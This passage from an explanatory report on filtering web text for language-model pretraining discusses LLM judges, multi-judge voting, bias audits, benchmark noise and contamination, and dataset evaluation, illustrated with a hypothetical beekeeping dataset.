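A curator can reduce the influence of a single idea of quality by asking for separate labels for different properties of a page. Idahl and colleagues examined Nemotron-CC, which combines classifiers to sort pages into five quality tiers. They used propella-1 to label 10,000 documents from each tier. Higher tiers were better on average, but even the "high" tier included pure marketing, thin content and incomplete documents. A curator could not tell from the tier alone which pages had these problems. With separate labels, a curator can drop the marketing and keep an incomplete but useful page. The labels still inherit the preferences of the models that supplied propella-1's training data.

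Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to help choose the criteria for *DataMan*. They selected texts that were unusually easy or unusually hard for a language model to predict, and asked GPT-4 to explain why. They used its answers to derive 13 criteria, including accuracy, originality and coherence, plus an overall score. GPT-4 then graded 35,700 documents on all 14 measures and sorted them into 15 subject areas, which cost $13,858, or about 39 cents per document. The researchers then trained a small model to reproduce these labels.

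Peng and colleagues trained their strongest language model on data filtered by the overall score alone. That score correlated highly with the others, so the extra scores may add less information than independent ones would. If GPT-4 is biased against a page's style, it could lower the page's scores for professionalism, coherence and structure together. They reported over 95% agreement between GPT-4 and people, but they tested this on 20 documents, ten clearly good and ten clearly poor. Few judges would get those wrong, and the test wouldn't show whether GPT-4 favours one decent page over another.

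Several scores also have to be combined somehow. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, chose the weights by experiment:

1. Give each of 25 quality scores a random weight, add them up and select the documents with the highest totals.
2. Train a small language model on the selection, and measure how well it predicts a separate validation text.
3. Repeat this with many sets of weights, and fit a statistical model that predicts the result from the weights.
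4. Use that model to search for better weights, and apply them to the full corpus.

The resulting model averaged 47.01 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 46.16 for the best single score and 43.78 for random selection. The best single score alone achieved about three quarters of the gain over random selection. Instead of judging the weights, the curator chooses validation text, and if that text contains no forum threads, nothing in the procedure rewards keeping them. Four of the scores also came from the same judge, Llama-3.3-70B.

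With labels for topic and format, a curator can correct the dataset more directly by choosing the mixture of topics and formats and using the quality score only to rank pages within each group. The mixture is worth controlling because much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit came from it. If the beekeeping curator keeps the top half of the articles and the top half of the forum threads, threads make up the same share of the dataset as before, even if the judge scores them lower than articles.

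This works only for the groups that have labels. Within forum threads, the judge could still reject posts written in dialect or in the writer's second language. If the threads really are worse than the articles, the quota also lets in poor pages. The labels also help only if the curator uses them. Negoiță and colleagues had labels for both topic and format but selected their final dataset by educational value alone, so the share of food pages could change.

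### Would a vote among judges help?

Using judges from different developers might cancel out the preferences of any one of them. Ali, Brack and colleagues built a filter this way for 35 European languages in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025). They used 511 documents that people had scored for educational value to pick the best judges from three model families, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They then trained a separate student on each judge's labels and kept a page only if all three students scored it highly.

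The students ranked pages very similarly, with correlations above 0.87, but Gemma's gave the highest scores on average and Llama's the lowest, so a fixed cut-off of 3 would have been stricter for some than for others. Ali and colleagues therefore used percentiles, and in their stricter version a page had to be in the top 30% for every student. Under that rule, 2.7% of pages would pass if the three rankings were unrelated, and 30% if they were identical. For bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.87, about 20% would pass, so the three students mostly select the same pages.

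Requiring unanimous approval keeps out pages that only one judge accepts for a strange reason, but it also discards good pages that only one judge rejects for a strange reason. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of good articles and 60% of good forum threads, with independent errors. All three accept 73% of the articles but only 22% of the threads, so the dataset is skewed further towards articles than it would be with one judge. Keeping a page if any judge accepts it would retain nearly all the articles and 94% of the threads, but also every irrelevant page that at least one judge wrongly accepted.

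A majority vote lies between these two rules, and its value depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right on 80% of pages and their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 90%. If all three are wrong on the same 10% of pages and their other errors are independent, the majority is right on 87%. If they are all wrong on the same 18%, the majority is right on only 82%, which is hardly better than one judge.

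Agreement between judges can't show how far their errors overlap, so the curator needs a gold sample. For keep-or-drop verdicts, the overlap follows from three figures:

share both judges get wrong = (A's error rate + B's error rate + their agreement − 1) / 2

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of pages and agree on 90%, they must both be wrong on the same 15%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 4%. When the subject is rare, the curator should calculate this overlap separately for pages that qualify and pages that don't.

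Ali and colleagues' student models could share errors because all three judges used the FineWeb-Edu prompt and the students used the same embedding model. The main experiments compared the three-judge filter with rule-based cleaning, so they don't show what the second and third judges added.

The audit by Stranisci and colleagues gives more direct evidence of shared preferences, though about harm and not about quality. Its guardrails came from three developers who had defined harm differently. Two of them agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, and the third, Meta's Llama-Guard, agreed with them at only 0.30 and 0.34. Yet all three flagged the same groups more often:

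| Guardrail | Mentions of men | Mentions of women | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Judges can therefore disagree often and still share a preference, which a vote would not remove. Part of the difference may come from the sentences themselves, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. One of those filters, a list of sexual words, also flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often. Some of the sentences may have come from adult advertising.

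The annotators, though, would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that a guardrail had flagged. They were two linguistics students whose agreement had a kappa of 0.46. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the rate for ordinary web text could be quite different.

### What an expert panel can settle

Experts can catch preferences that all the models share, but they need a clear question. In a pilot for Ali and colleagues' study, some annotators partly misunderstood the FineWeb-Edu scale despite written guidelines, and the researchers then added a training session. With training, at least two of each document's three annotators gave the same score 78.5% of the time. On a few documents, their scores were more than three points apart on the 0 to 5 scale, which Ali and colleagues attributed to real differences of opinion.

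Deas and colleagues recruited annotators who were all native speakers of African American Language with a background in linguistics. The annotators agreed well on whether a text contained features of the dialect (kappa 0.75) and fairly well on whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). Kappa was only 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to produce, and −0.02, no better than chance, on whether it reinforced stereotypes.

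The result of a majority vote on the last two questions would depend largely on who was on the panel. Experts are more useful for factual questions, such as whether a mite treatment is safe or whether a page is typical of how beekeepers write. The curator then has to decide which of these pages belong in the dataset and write that decision into the prompt.

### The case for a single judge

There are still good reasons to use one judge. It costs less, and it applies the same criterion everywhere, so a curator who finds that it undervalues forum threads can correct this with a quota or one new line in the prompt. It's much harder to find out why a page is missing when three judges' scores are combined using fitted weights. High correlations like those between Ali and colleagues' student models also suggest that a second judge often adds little. Single-score filters have improved benchmark results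 too, and both *DataMan* and *Meta-rater* contain evidence that one good score gives most of the benefit of a larger set.

The benchmark argument is weaker when the concern is a missing kind of text, because a filter could remove all of that text without lowering the scores if the benchmarks don't cover it. Myntti and colleagues note that their benchmarks disadvantage a model trained on song lyrics because none of them tests poetic ability. Deas and colleagues note that common benchmarks, which draw on exams and video captions, are unlikely to contain African American Language.

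The other advantages depend on someone inspecting the results. A consistent judge is easy to correct only once the curator knows what it gets wrong.

### An audit by changing the judge

A curator can look for such preferences by comparing the relevant pages that the filter kept with those it rejected. Restricting the comparison to relevant pages matters, because a country with few beekeepers will have few pages in the dataset even if the filter is fair. The sample of rejected pages can come from the test of recall, with the same weights. People then label each page by:

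- **Source**, such as forums, shops, government sites and PDF files. Idahl and colleagues found that 21.4% of German text from PDFs was of "excellent" quality, compared with 2.4% of German web pages in FineWeb-2, so leaving out a source can matter as much as the filter.
- **Region.** Web addresses aren't enough for this. Lucy and colleagues could assign only about 10% of sites to a country by endings such as ".uk", but 63% by the places named on their "about" pages.
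- **Format and style**, including whether the writing is formal and whether the author seems to be a native speaker.
- **Viewpoint.** Some beekeepers treat varroa with chemicals and others refuse to, and a judge might take one side's pages for misinformation. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, all three guardrails flagged a sentence attacking the Democratic Party's immigration policy, while an annotator worried about losing a political point of view.

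If a curator tests 40 groups at the usual 95% confidence level, about two will appear to differ from the rest by chance. Stranisci and colleagues adjusted their statistical tests for this. The curator can do the same, or check any surprising result on new pages.

The next step is to give the same pages and prompt to a judge from another developer. If the prompt asks for a grade, the curator should set each judge's cut-off so that both keep the same number of pages. Otherwise, a judge that gives higher grades overall will appear to favour every kind of page. The curator should also run the original judge on the same pages again, to see how many verdicts change through noise alone.

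Here is how the result might look for 1,000 relevant beekeeping pages:

| Kind of page | Relevant pages | Original judge keeps | New judge keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and lessons | 300 | 270 (90%) | 240 (80%) |
| Forum threads | 400 | 200 (50%) | 290 (73%) |
| Shop pages with advice | 200 | 150 (75%) | 90 (45%) |
| Official guidance and forms | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 650 |

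Both judges have a recall of 65%, but they produce different datasets. If both accept the same 520 pages, each also keeps 130 that the other rejects, a fifth of its selection. If the original judge changes only 20 of its own acceptances when it repeats the task, most of that difference isn't noise. The original judge seems to rate forum threads too low, and the new one seems to do the same with shop pages. The curator could add a line about each type of page to the prompt and run both judges again on new pages.

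Official guidance is the hardest case because both judges keep the same low share of it, so the swap alone would suggest no problem. Comparing kept and rejected pages reveals the gap because people, not models, decided which pages were relevant. Someone who knows the subject should read the 70 rejected pages to see what they have in common.

The curator can then train a student on each judge's labels and compare the two resulting datasets, since a student may exaggerate or miss its teacher's preferences. This roughly doubles the cost of a filter, but a filter as cheap as SIEVE's would still be affordable. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing filter word lists together with how often they flag different groups. For a dataset built with a judge, publishing a table like the one above would similarly let people who download the dataset see which kinds of page it lacks.

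## Testing the dataset by training models on it

An audit that finds that two judges select different beekeeping pages doesn't show which selection produces a better model. To find out, the curator can train one model on each dataset, keeping the architecture, the number of training tokens, the settings and the test questions the same. Any difference in scores too large to be chance should then come from the data.

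### Starting from scratch or from a partly trained model

In DataComp-LM, a public benchmark for methods of selecting training data, participants train every model from scratch. At one of its smaller scales, they select 8.2 billion tokens from a shared pool of Common Crawl text and use a fixed recipe to train a 400-million-parameter model. This works for general web text, but a small model trained from scratch on medical pages alone would probably do little better than guessing on a medical exam, whichever pages were used.

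Essential AI used a variant that needs less computing. It trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, the general web dataset. It then continued training this model for another 80 billion tokens on each dataset under test, while lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to zero. For comparison, it finished one model on more of DCLM-baseline. According to *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, this gives clearer results on difficult tests than training from scratch on 80 billion tokens. Testing six datasets this way takes 800 billion tokens of training in total, while training six models from scratch on 400 billion tokens each would take 2.4 trillion.

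The result applies to data used at the end of training, after the model has learned general English. It might help more or less if the developer mixed it in from the beginning.

A fixed token budget also puts small datasets at a disadvantage. OpenWebMath has 12 billion tokens, so a training run of 80 billion tokens goes through it almost seven times, whereas the same run would use only part of Essential AI's medical dataset, which has 433 billion. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found repeated text nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes. OpenWebMath's score therefore partly reflects its size. To compare which criterion picks better pages, a curator should draw the same number of tokens from each dataset.

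### Results in mathematics

Essential AI tested the mathematics datasets on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems) and the mathematics questions in MMLU:

| Dataset | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath 3+ | 26.4% ± 1.4 | 11.7% ± 0.4 | 32.3% ± 1.5 |
| Mathematics label, ranked by FineMath's student | 22.4% ± 1.3 | 11.5% ± 0.4 | 30.9% ± 1.5 |
| Top Math (labels only) | 21.3% ± 1.3 | 11.0% ± 0.4 | 30.5% ± 1.5 |
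| OpenWebMath | 14.6% ± 1.1 | 9.3% ± 0.4 | 29.9% ± 1.5 |
| MegaMath Web, top 10% | 9.8% ± 0.9 | 7.9% ± 0.3 | 29.9% ± 1.5 |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.8% ± 0.7 | 4.4% ± 0.3 | 27.0% ± 1.4 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and a 95% margin is about twice as wide. All the specialised datasets clearly beat general web text on GSM8K and MATH. FineMath 3+ leads the next dataset by 4.0 points on GSM8K, with a 95% margin of about 3.7, so the lead is probably not just due to which questions were chosen. On the other tests, the two score too closely to tell which is better.

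These errors appear to cover only the choice of test questions. Training again on the same pages in a different order would also change the score somewhat, but Essential AI doesn't report any repeat runs.

Essential AI's headline figure for mathematics, 8.0% below the best dataset, is the average over the three tests for the dataset it ranked with FineMath's student model. Top Math, which relies on labels alone, is about 11% below the best dataset.

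### Why a less mathematical dataset scored higher

FineMath 3+ had the highest mathematics scores, even though Essential AI labelled only 61.9% of its documents as mathematics and at least one other dataset had a higher share.

This could mean that the subject label is too narrow. GSM8K problems involve things such as prices and quantities, and a solved exercise in physics or economics gives practice in the same kind of step-by-step calculation. If the label is too narrow, a curator who wants a model that calculates well should keep such pages, and the criterion would be wrong even if the filter applied it accurately.

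Alternatively, FineMath may score well because it suits the test. Its classifier looks for mathematics at high-school and early undergraduate level, which *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* says "directly caters to GSM8K and MATH". In that case the score shows that the pages resemble the test, and it is of little use to someone building a model for research mathematicians. A page that proves a theorem in topology is mathematics, but it won't help a model solve arithmetic word problems.

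The second row of the table is the closest to a direct test. Essential AI applied FineMath's student only to documents labelled as mathematics, and the GSM8K score was 4.0 points lower, as one would expect if the physics and economics pages help. But FineMath's text was also re-extracted with a tool designed for mathematics, and Essential AI's was not, so damaged formulas could also explain the gap. It would be more informative to remove the 38% of FineMath 3+ without a mathematics label, train on the rest, and compare the result with that of training on a random sample of FineMath 3+ of the same size.

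### Results in medicine and code

In medicine, the subject labels alone achieved little. The large gain came when Essential AI also required a high score from the classifier behind DCLM-baseline, which favours text resembling chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations:

| Dataset | CareQA | MedMCQA | MedQA-USMLE | PubMedQA | MMLU-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | 26.9% ± 0.6 | 31.6% ± 0.7 | 25.9% ± 1.2 | 70.6% ± 2.0 | 31.0% ± 1.5 |
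| TheBlueScrubs, an earlier medical dataset | 25.1% ± 0.6 | 32.2% ± 0.7 | 25.3% ± 1.2 | 69.2% ± 2.1 | 25.7% ± 1.4 |
| Medical labels | 27.7% ± 0.6 | 32.5% ± 0.7 | 28.1% ± 1.3 | 67.0% ± 2.1 | 29.5% ± 1.5 |
| Medical labels and DCLM classifier | 31.5% ± 0.6 | 32.7% ± 0.7 | 30.1% ± 1.3 | 68.6% ± 2.1 | 39.2% ± 1.6 |

Adding the classifier raised MMLU-Med by 9.7 points and CareQA by 3.8, but MedMCQA by only 0.2. If the model had only learned more medicine, the gains should have been more even. The classifier may have selected pages with questions and answers, which would make the model better at one style of exam as well as more knowledgeable. The results for code were similar. Models trained on Essential AI's two web-code datasets scored 29.0% and 47.0% on the computer science questions in MMLU. The dataset with the higher score used the DCLM classifier, but it also included mathematics pages.

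The unspecialised dataset had the highest PubMedQA score. Its lead over the medical labels is 3.6 points, with a margin of error of nearly 6, so it could be chance. Each PubMedQA question comes with the research abstract it is about, so careful reading may matter more than medical knowledge. Someone who looked only at PubMedQA would see no reason to build a medical dataset, even though the MMLU-Med scores on their own suggest a strong one.

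Some tests are too small to distinguish between the datasets. On a stricter version of HumanEval, the four models that Essential AI trained for code scored between 26.2% and 28.7%, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Two models would have to differ by roughly ten points before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

### SIEVE's gain and the noise between runs

Zhang and colleagues tested SIEVE's quality filter on DataComp-LM by using it to filter DCLM-baseline further. The core score, an average over 22 tasks on which random guessing gets 0, rose from 0.1761 to 0.1790.

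Yu and colleagues trained models of the same size for the same number of tokens with five random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the data. The core score had a standard deviation of 0.0036 to 0.0039, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0053. SIEVE's gain of 0.0029 does not exceed this noise, since two equally good datasets would differ by at least that much in nearly six out of ten comparisons. It would take about 13 runs on each dataset for a true difference of this size to reach the edge of the 95% margin of error.

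The filter may still have helped. An average over a longer list of tasks also rose, from 0.0946 to 0.1008, and MMLU rose from 23.9% to 26.0%. But these scores come from the same models, so they are not independent confirmation. Both MMLU scores are also close to the 25% expected from guessing. A small model that can't answer the questions may favour one answer letter, and its score then depends on how often that letter is right.

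Zhang and colleagues' version of the baseline scored lower than the one on the public leaderboard. They suspect that the baseline's original builders retrained several times and reported the best result. If so, luck could easily account for the gap, because with a standard deviation of 0.0037, the best of ten runs on the same data would beat the average by about 0.0057, twice SIEVE's gain. A curator who tries ten filters and reports the best score also risks mistaking luck for improvement, and should retrain on that filter's data with new seeds.

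They trained no models on their climate, AI, politics or mainstream-knowledge datasets. The evidence for those filters is their agreement with GPT-4o and, for mainstream knowledge, the vote on disputed snippets.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

Curators test datasets on small models because large ones cost too much to train, and then assume that the best dataset for a small model is also the best at full size. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, with three seeds each. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at one billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Pairs of very different datasets are probably easier to rank correctly, so the rate may be lower for two versions of one filter. Even at one billion parameters, scores for some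 datasets varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

Small models gave reliable rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but not on SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations. Recording the probability that a model gave to the correct answer also helped. If this rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, accuracy doesn't change, but the model has improved. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of the winners on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, with 0.01% of the computing.

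*Signal and Noise* (2025) gives a way to choose benchmarks in advance. For each benchmark, it divides the spread of scores across models by the variation in one model's score over its last checkpoints, the copies saved near the end of training. This ratio correlated at 0.79 with how well model rankings from small runs held up at larger scale. Checkpoints from a single run are enough to estimate the noise, so the curator doesn't need to repeat the training with other seeds.

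Strict filters can look better in short runs than in long ones. Yu and colleagues cleaned the same 17.7 billion tokens in several ways and trained models of three sizes, with longer training for the larger ones. Their own method, ReScraper, uses a small language model to edit, rewrite or delete pages:

| Cleaning method | Tokens left (billions) | Core score, 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
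|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 0.133 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| C4's rules | 5.1 | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.241 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0 | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.279 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 | 0.153 | 0.273 | 0.318 |

FineWeb's rules ranked second of these five with the smallest model and fourth with the largest, while RefinedWeb's rose from last to second. Repetition probably explains part of FineWeb's drop, because training went through the remaining text fewer than two times for the smallest model but almost eleven times for the largest. Specialised datasets are often small, so a long training run would repeat them just as heavily.

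In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) found a different reversal, in which filtered data gave better results with a larger model but worse results with a smaller one. They continued training Llama 2, which had seen little Portuguese, on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They trained a second copy for two passes on only the 10 billion tokens that classifiers had scored highly for education or science. On a collection of more than 40 Portuguese tasks, the second model scored 37.6 and the first 34.6, although the second had used a fifth of the computing. (The text of the paper gives the second model's score as 36.3, which is still higher.) With smaller models of 1.1 billion parameters, the full corpus won by 14.4 to 13.7, so a curator who tested only at that size would have kept all the text.

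But the reversal depends on the token budget. When both small models trained on 20 billion tokens, the one trained on selected text scored higher, 13.7 to 13.0. Almeida and colleagues report no repeat runs, so a gap of 0.7 could be noise. The advantage at 7 billion parameters is more convincing because it appears in every category of task, though it ranges from about 9 points in general knowledge and 8 in exams to almost zero in common sense and text understanding.

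Using identical settings for every dataset can also produce the wrong winner. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared DCLM with a version from which more duplicates had gone. The original won at one learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step, where *η* is the learning rate:

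change in loss ≈ −*η* × alignment + ½ × *η*² × curvature

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a larger drop is better. Alignment measures how well a training step on the dataset also improves predictions on the validation text, and curvature measures how much of that improvement is lost when the step is too large. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 10 and a curvature of 30, and dataset B has an alignment of 9 and a curvature of 10. At a learning rate of 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.46 and B by 0.44. At 0.2, A lowers it by 1.4 and B by 1.6.

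Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a tiny learning rate for small test runs, at least 30 times lower than usual. They ranked 23 datasets this way, and the ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the one from billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. The ranking used loss on general text, so a curator with a specialised dataset would have to supply validation text on its subject.

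### Better scores without better predictions

A filter can raise benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting the text the curator wanted to match. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an Apple study first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined filters that learn quality from a trusted collection of text. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text. As the selections became stricter, accuracy on ARC Easy generally rose, but loss on the trusted collection usually fell at first and then rose again. With two of the collections, the strictest selections gave a higher loss than unfiltered text.

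The cause is in the way the classifier ranks pages. It learns to tell trusted text from web text, so its score depends on a ratio:

score = *p*(trusted) / (*p*(trusted) + *p*(web))

Here *p* is how common a kind of page is in each collection. Suppose formal lessons make up 30% of the trusted text and 1% of the web, while chatty explanations make up 70% and 20%. Lessons score 0.97 and chatty explanations 0.78. A filter that keeps the top 1% of the web keeps only lessons, even though most of the trusted text is chatty. A model trained on those pages gets better at lessons and worse at everything else in the trusted collection.

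Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing a trusted collection into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest. The highest-scoring parts were also the most similar to ARC Easy, which explains why accuracy rose.

They still see a use for such filters. In one experiment, they selected the fifth of the web text most like a collection of chatbot instructions, and a model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then used this selection as the trusted text, filtered the web again and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, so the filtered text was better training data than the trusted text itself. They advise using filters mainly to remove bad text, because a small set of supposedly excellent pages lacks diversity.

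These filters had no written criterion. A student model trained on a teacher's verdicts learns from both accepted and rejected pages, so the ratio doesn't apply in the same way, but a very strict cut-off could still favour the most typical pages. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) rewrote 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia, and FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. They consider their results in line with the Apple study.

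### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, searched the training data of two open models, OLMo-1 and its successor OLMo-2, for questions from MMLU. It estimated that 1% of the questions were in OLMo-1's data and 24% were in OLMo-2's. These figures include false alarms such as "Which of the following statements is true?", but some matches were real. One educational website had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section with answers and explanations, and its pages were in DCLM.

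Filters can make this worse, because many quality classifiers favour pages of exam questions with explanations. If a filter keeps 10% of all pages but 80% of such pages, their share of the dataset rises eightfold. *Gaperon* found that some quality filters increase the proportion of leaked questions.

Its developers also deliberately trained models on test questions. A 24-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU rose from 52.2% to 79.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on CareQA, a medical test, rose from 39.4% to as much as 56.3%, even though CareQA was left out of the leaked material. The leaked questions may cover some of the same facts, or the model may have become better at multiple-choice questions in general. Either way, a score on a medical benchmark can rise substantially without a medical dataset.

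Essential AI removed text that shared 13 consecutive words with questions from its main benchmarks. This catches copies but misses paraphrases and word problems with the names and numbers changed.

Leaks don't explain every gain. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a filter that beat random selection by 4.13 points. Removing matching text from the training data reduced the lead to 3.40 points, and dropping the affected questions from the test instead left it at 4.16. Some matches were harmless because the training data contained the encyclopaedia passage behind a question but not the answer. These checks also rely on matching words, so they could have missed paraphrased questions.

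### Subjects without a benchmark

Essential AI tested its datasets in mathematics, code, medicine and science, which all have established benchmarks. A topic such as beekeeping has no standard benchmark, and a model's score on a general one such as MMLU would barely change if the filter removed every forum thread on varroa mites.

The curator can instead measure loss on beekeeping text that neither the filter nor the model has seen. People should choose this text, because a sample of pages that the filter accepted would favour its own preferences. Continuing to train an open model, as Almeida and colleagues did, avoids the cost of building one, though a model that already knows a lot about bees may show little difference between datasets. The results for the two judges' datasets might look like this:

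| Held-out text | Loss, original judge's dataset | Loss, new judge's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and lessons | 2.41 | 2.44 |
| Forum threads | 2.95 | 2.83 |
| Shop pages with advice | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Official guidance and forms | 2.60 | 2.60 |

The average losses over the four kinds are almost equal, at about 2.65 and 2.64, so reporting only the average would hide the trade-off between forum threads and shop pages. Either dataset could still contain too little official guidance, even though the losses on it are equal. To check, the curator could add the rejected official pages to one dataset and train again.

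Low loss shows that a model predicts beekeepers' writing well, including their mistakes. If forum posts repeat a dangerous dose of a mite treatment, a model that has learned that dose will predict those posts better than one that hasn't. The curator therefore also needs questions whose answers experts have checked, such as which treatment is safe while honey is on the hive.

With 200 questions, the scores of two models that each get about half right would have to differ by roughly ten percentage points to rule out chance, so it helps to also record the probability each model gives the correct answer. The experts should write the questions from their own experience instead of adapting them from web pages, which may be in the training data. The curator should use half of the questions to choose between filters and save the other half until the choice is final.
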